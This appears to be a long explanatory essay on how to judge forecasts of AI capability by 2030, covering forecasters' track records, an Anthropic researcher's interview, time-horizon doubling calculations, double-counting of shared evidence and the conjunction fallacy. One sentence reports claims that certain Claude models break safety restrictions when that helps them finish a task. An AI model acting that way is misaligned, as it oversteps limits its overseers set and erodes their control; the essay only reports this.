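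In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted this progress. Marcus, a prominent sceptic, called the prediction "pure fantasy". He was clearly wrong about what AI could do, which is the part of the argument he has written about most.

Todd thinks company leaders' forecasts came closest. He suggests that a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. He calls the predictions a little too optimistic, but a delay of up to three times the forecast period is a large error for anyone planning around the date. In the terms used for *AI 2027*, progress ran at between 33% and 100% of the predicted pace.

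Anthropic's most ambitious claim is still open. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this was unlikely. AI has since produced mathematics at that level, but the claim also covers fields such as biology and engineering, where the evidence is much weaker.

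*Situational Awareness*, an influential 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has a similar record so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that models anyone can download would fade away.

Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI shows how one bad estimate can spoil several good ones. According to Scott Alexander's review, which a reader quotes beneath *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computation would become. But she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of 3.7 and 243.

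Cautious forecasters, like most people, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and none has appeared. This doesn't count against the faster forecasts, because many of their supporters expected the same. Todd, for example, wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. The economy would be evidence against the faster forecasts only if it stayed normal for several years after AI could do most office work.

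### Limits of the track record

Scoring forecasts early makes them look too low. If someone predicts a benchmark score for the end of 2026, a model could exceed it by July, but no one can know the prediction was too high until the year is over. Todd scored the forecasts in October, when the underestimates were already visible. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of the year may turn out to be too high, but he could not yet count it as an error.

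The questions are also few and closely related. Better reasoning models raise mathematics and programming scores and lengthen time horizons, so a forecaster who missed that development would be wrong on all three. If the errors of five forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, their average is about as informative as 1.5 independent forecasts, because 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) is about 1.5. Ranking experts, superforecasters and company leaders on so little evidence is risky.

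Benchmark scores are easier to forecast than employment because benchmarks have fixed rules and frequent results, and a forecaster can extend a recent trend. Employment depends on adoption, demand, law and the business cycle as well as on AI capability, and the outcome may not be known for a decade. Accurate forecasts of FrontierMath scores are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can predict how many accountants there will be in 2030.

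Most of the graded predictions in *AI 2027* come from the part of the story in which AI improves without transforming the world. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts says *AI 2027* combines a story about ordinary progress until early 2027 with one about a sudden leap, and points out that the first can be accurate even if the second is not. The blog's author thinks that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect complications make much the same predictions until AI is close to AGI. Lifland disagrees. He expects useful evidence before then but fears that it will be easy to misread, so people may not change their minds.

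No claim about 2030 can be tested yet. The forecast of a SAR in 2027 will be the first major test, but it may be hard to score because the milestone depends on a choice that companies may never have to make.

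## How to judge a claim about 2030

Seven questions help in judging a claim about how capable AI will be by 2030:

1. What exactly must the AI do, and whom must it match?
2. Is the date a mode, a median or part of a story?
3. What does the forecast assume?
4. Does the evidence come from independent sources, or from one dataset used several times?
5. Can outsiders check it?
6. What does the speaker gain?
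7. What observation would count against it?

In an interview published in November 2026, for example, Anthropic researcher Tao Lin said he expected AI to equal or beat the best human expert in almost every field by about the end of 2027. Lin works on safeguards, which means monitoring requests to Claude and blocking harmful ones. Palisade Research, which interviewed him, is a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI and opposes building superhuman AI for now. Free Press Journal notes that the forecast is Lin's own and not Anthropic's.

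### What Lin predicts

Indulgexpress' *Will humans become permanently unemployable?* quotes Lin's definition of broadly superhuman AI as "as good as or better than the best expert at almost every field". The fields he gives as examples are programming, filmmaking and politics. His definition is close to TED-AI and harder to meet than LEAP's version of AGI, which only has to match a strong professional. The word "almost" leaves open how many fields AI could still fail in. Politics is also hard to judge, since the best expert could be whoever is best at winning elections, drafting laws or negotiating treaties.

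Most headlines covered a different prediction, that nearly everyone will become permanently unemployable. This prediction concerns economic effect, and Lin gave no date for it. According to Infobae's *Un investigador de Anthropic advierte que casi todos los humanos van a* (2026), he said no when Palisade asked whether it would happen within 15 months. He expects a large gap between AI being able to replace everyone and actually doing so, partly because companies would first have to build billions of robots.

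A third figure changed meaning as it spread. Lin gave about a 20% chance that AI would take humanity "out of the equation". People repeated this as a forecast of extinction, although he had said in the same answer that he didn't think direct extinction was that likely.

Press reports of the interview give no probability for the end of 2027, so the date could be Lin's median, his modal year or a rough guess. If it is his median, he gives a 50% chance, which is in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range of 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028. If it is his modal year, the chance could be 25% or less. Christiano's forecast is easier to use because it includes a probability, a period and a condition. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports it as a one-in-three chance within a year if nobody slows down.

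Lin said broadly superhuman AI was about 1.3 years away, but it isn't clear what date he was counting from. Palisade published the interview on 15 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become*, and 1.3 years from then is early March 2028. For his figure to match the end of 2027, he must have been speaking around mid-September.

The reports also don't say whether Lin's date allows for a slowdown, although he wants AI companies to slow their research to about a quarter of its pace. If they had slowed down in mid-September, and progress had slowed by the same factor, the remaining 1.3 years of work would have taken 5.2 years, until late 2031. If they slowed down in mid-2027, the last six months of work would take two years, until mid-2029. So readers can't tell whether Lin expects expert-level AI in 2027 or expects it only if companies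 ignore his advice.

### Where the evidence comes from

Lin's job may let him see models that the public can't, but the press reports mention no data or calculation behind his date. If he spoke in September, he can't have relied on METR's study of Anthropic, which wasn't published until 5 November, but he may have seen some of the same internal results. Someone who counts Lin and METR as independent sources could be counting part of Anthropic's data twice.

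Palisade's choice of interviewees also matters. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts, and that Palisade acknowledges the series has too many safety staff to be representative. One interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half. A December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts got 1,489 responses, with a median of 10% for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, so that sample isn't fully representative either, but it is much less selective than Palisade's.

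Outsiders can't check Lin's forecast, and they can only partly check METR's study because Anthropic redacted much of it. Mother Jones points out that companies decide how much access METR gets, and that Anthropic now plans to give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Relying on companies for access could make reviewers more lenient, but METR still found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion about the risks of automated research.

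Lin had a possible financial motive. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, four days after Palisade published the interview, and the offering raised $93.5 billion. Staff pay includes shares, and a prediction that the company's products will soon beat every expert could make those shares more attractive.

But much of what Lin said would not help sell shares. He said that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 break safety restrictions when this helps them finish a task, and that people should be angry with him and everyone else who develops AI. Palisade also has an interest, because alarming interviews support its campaign. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of the series to distrust her because the company pays her.

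A motive doesn't make a claim false, and sceptics have motives too. LeCun, for example, has a company. A speaker's motives matter most when listeners have only the speaker's word to go on. Others can reproduce METR's success rate, so readers don't need to consider what METR gains from it. Lin's motives matter more because his date rests entirely on his judgement.

### What would count against the forecast

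The clearest refutation would be if AI were still worse than leading experts in many fields at the end of 2027, but even that could take time to establish. When Redwood Research examined Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, it warned that judging the outcome could take longer if companies didn't quickly release their best models.

Lin also gave an earlier checkpoint when he predicted that, within a year, people will be able to leave an AI alone and it will keep creating smarter ones. If Anthropic's researchers are still choosing most of the experiments in autumn 2027, his date will look too early. Tests of paid work could count against his date sooner. The best agent completed 16.1% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index in July 2026. If agents still fail most of them in mid-2027, it will be hard to believe that AI is six months from matching the best designers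 and filmmakers.

Low unemployment would not count against Lin's date, because he expects the use of AI to keep lagging behind its capability. NDTV's *All Humans Will Become Unemployable* contrasts his remarks with a March study by Anthropic's economists, who found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI. The economists also found this kind of lag in computing and mathematical jobs, where they estimated that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks but actual use covered 33%.

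Lin's forecast is the opinion of one well-placed person who has not published his reasons. It is a reason to take the end of 2027 seriously, but it should hardly change the views of anyone who already knows the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

### How the start and the growth rate change the date

Another way to judge a predicted date is to change the numbers behind it. The table below shows when AI could do a work-year task (2,000 hours) with 80% success, for two starting horizons and three constant doubling times. The higher horizon, 3.1 hours, comes from METR's tasks in April 2026. The lower one, 16 minutes, is Naam's estimate for real work inside OpenAI in October.

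| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours, April 2026 | 9.3 | 37 months: May 2029 | 65 months: September 2031 | 112 months: August 2035 |
| 16 minutes, October 2026 | 12.9 | 51 months: January 2031 | 90 months: April 2034 | 154 months: August 2039 |

The lower start is about a twelfth of the higher one, which adds only 3.5 doublings, or 14 months at four months each. (The dates in the first column differ by 20 months because the lower figure is also six months more recent.) Slowing the doubling time from four months to seven adds 28 months even from the higher start. A doubling time of five and a half months from 3.1 hours takes as long as one of four months from 16 minutes. An error of a month and a half in the doubling time can therefore matter as much as a twelvefold error in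 what AI can do today. Mowshowitz similarly argues that small changes in acceleration can move the date dramatically.

All three growth rates have some support. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubles every seven months, which multiplies it by 3.3 each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, put the recent rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of compute spending. That share has since grown to more than half, but METR's November results showed no slowdown on checkable tasks.

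A twelve-month doubling time may be less pessimistic than it looks, because OpenAI's records imply even slower growth at 80% success. Those data are weak, but anyone who chooses the 16-minute starting point because it comes from real work should also consider the growth rate from the same work, rather than simply use the four-month doubling time from METR's benchmark.

The same calculation gives a rough test of Lin's date. To reach a work-year by the end of 2027, the horizon would have to double every 2.2 months from the higher starting point, or about every five weeks from the lower one. If it doubled every four months from the higher starting point, it would reach only about 108 hours by then, less than three working weeks. For Lin's forecast to hold, growth would therefore have to accelerate sharply, unless AI can beat the best experts without being able to do year-long tasks.

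Acceleration would also make the starting point matter less. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the lower starting point adds only about five months.

### Combining forecasts that share evidence

Several forecasts can be more informative than one, but only if they concern the same event, because an average of dates for different events isn't a forecast of any of them. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the date when AI gains a particular ability, the date when it affects the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

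The next danger is counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose a reader gives a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, which is odds of 1 to 4. The reader then learns of METR's study and judges its findings three times as likely if a SAR will arrive in 2027 as if it won't. The odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. If the reader instead hears about the study from three forecasters and triples the odds each time, they become 27 to 4, or 87%, even though there is still only one study.

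This is a real risk with the November 2026 forecasts, since the AI Futures Project and Christiano both relied on METR's study. Mother Jones notes that Cotra, who also warned of superintelligence within a year, works at METR and is married to Christiano.

One simple remedy is to group forecasts by their main evidence, average within each group, and then average the groups. Suppose three forecasts rely on METR's study and put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at 60%, 55% and 50%. A fourth extends revenue trends and puts it at 20%, and a fifth uses success rates inside companies and puts it at 10%. The plain average is 39%. If the first three count as one forecast of 55%, the average falls to 28%.

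Equal weights are only a starting point, and a reader who trusts METR's study more than the revenue trend should give the study more weight. The three similar forecasts are still useful as a group because they show that different people drew much the same conclusion from the study, but they don't protect against an error in the study itself. If Anthropic's promised analysis put the acceleration at 1.3 instead of 2, all three would probably fail.

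In April and May 2026, the LEAP panel estimated when AGI would arrive. Its answers are independent of METR's November study only because the panel hadn't seen it. They are a useful estimate of what informed people believed before the study, but they don't show that the panel disagreed with it.

### Why detailed stories feel likely

One forecaster might predict that a leading AI company will stop training new models for six months in 2028. Another might predict that an AI agent will shut down a hospital network, Congress will hold hearings, and a leading AI company will then stop training for six months in 2028. The second prediction can't be more probable, because every future that fits it also fits the first. Many people would still find it more believable because it supplies a cause. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

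The probability of a whole story is the probability of its first event, multiplied by the probability of each later event given all the events before it. If an attack has a 20% chance, hearings after such an attack 70%, and a halt after both 30%, the story has about a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Readers can easily forget how unlikely the whole sequence is, because each step seems reasonable once they have accepted the one before.

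When multiplying the probabilities of a claim's parts, each probability must be estimated given the parts before it, because the parts may not be independent. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, built its AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agree on binding limits. These have 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG chose questions that were as independent as possible, discarded implausible or less relevant combinations and grouped the rest into about ten types of scenario, which it describes as "not predictive".

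Some of the answers still depend on each other, and multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent can make a coherent scenario look far less likely than it is. For example, CFG considers an all-out AI race between the US and Chinese governments unrealistic unless AI can automate AI research. Suppose such automation has a 40% chance of happening, and a race has a 60% chance if it does and none if it doesn't. The chance of a race is then 24%, which is also the chance of both, because a race never happens without automation. A sceptic who multiplied 40% by 24% would get 9.6%.

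A story's low probability is also weak evidence against its main claim. AI could match top experts by 2030 through thousands of different sequences of events, and the chance that it does so is the sum of their probabilities.

Kokotajlo and colleagues defend the detail in *AI 2027* by arguing that concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right. They also compare their work to war games about Taiwan, which are useful for the questions they raise even if no war unfolds that way.

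Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was specific enough to check. He wrote it in 2021, before ChatGPT, and correctly expected AI models that reason step by step and training runs costing $100 million. He also made clear errors, some of which Astral Codex Ten lists. He expected US restrictions on chip exports in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he predicted, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda he predicted didn't appear. Nobody could have found these mistakes if he had written only that AI would become important and politically sensitive.

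This reply is a good defence of writing detailed scenarios, but it doesn't make them more probable. Detail is valuable because people can test a detailed forecast sooner. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade *AI 2027* within a year of publishing it, whereas there is little in Lin's forecast to grade before autumn 2027.

Stories of slow progress should be judged the same way. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that people will broadly acknowledge that language models have reached a plateau, that most breakthroughs won't come from greater general intelligence, and that AI still won't write clever prose or generate great business ideas. The story holds only if all of its predictions come true together, even though it may feel more sober than *AI 2027*. By November 2026 the prediction about prose was holding up well, but the one about a plateau was not.
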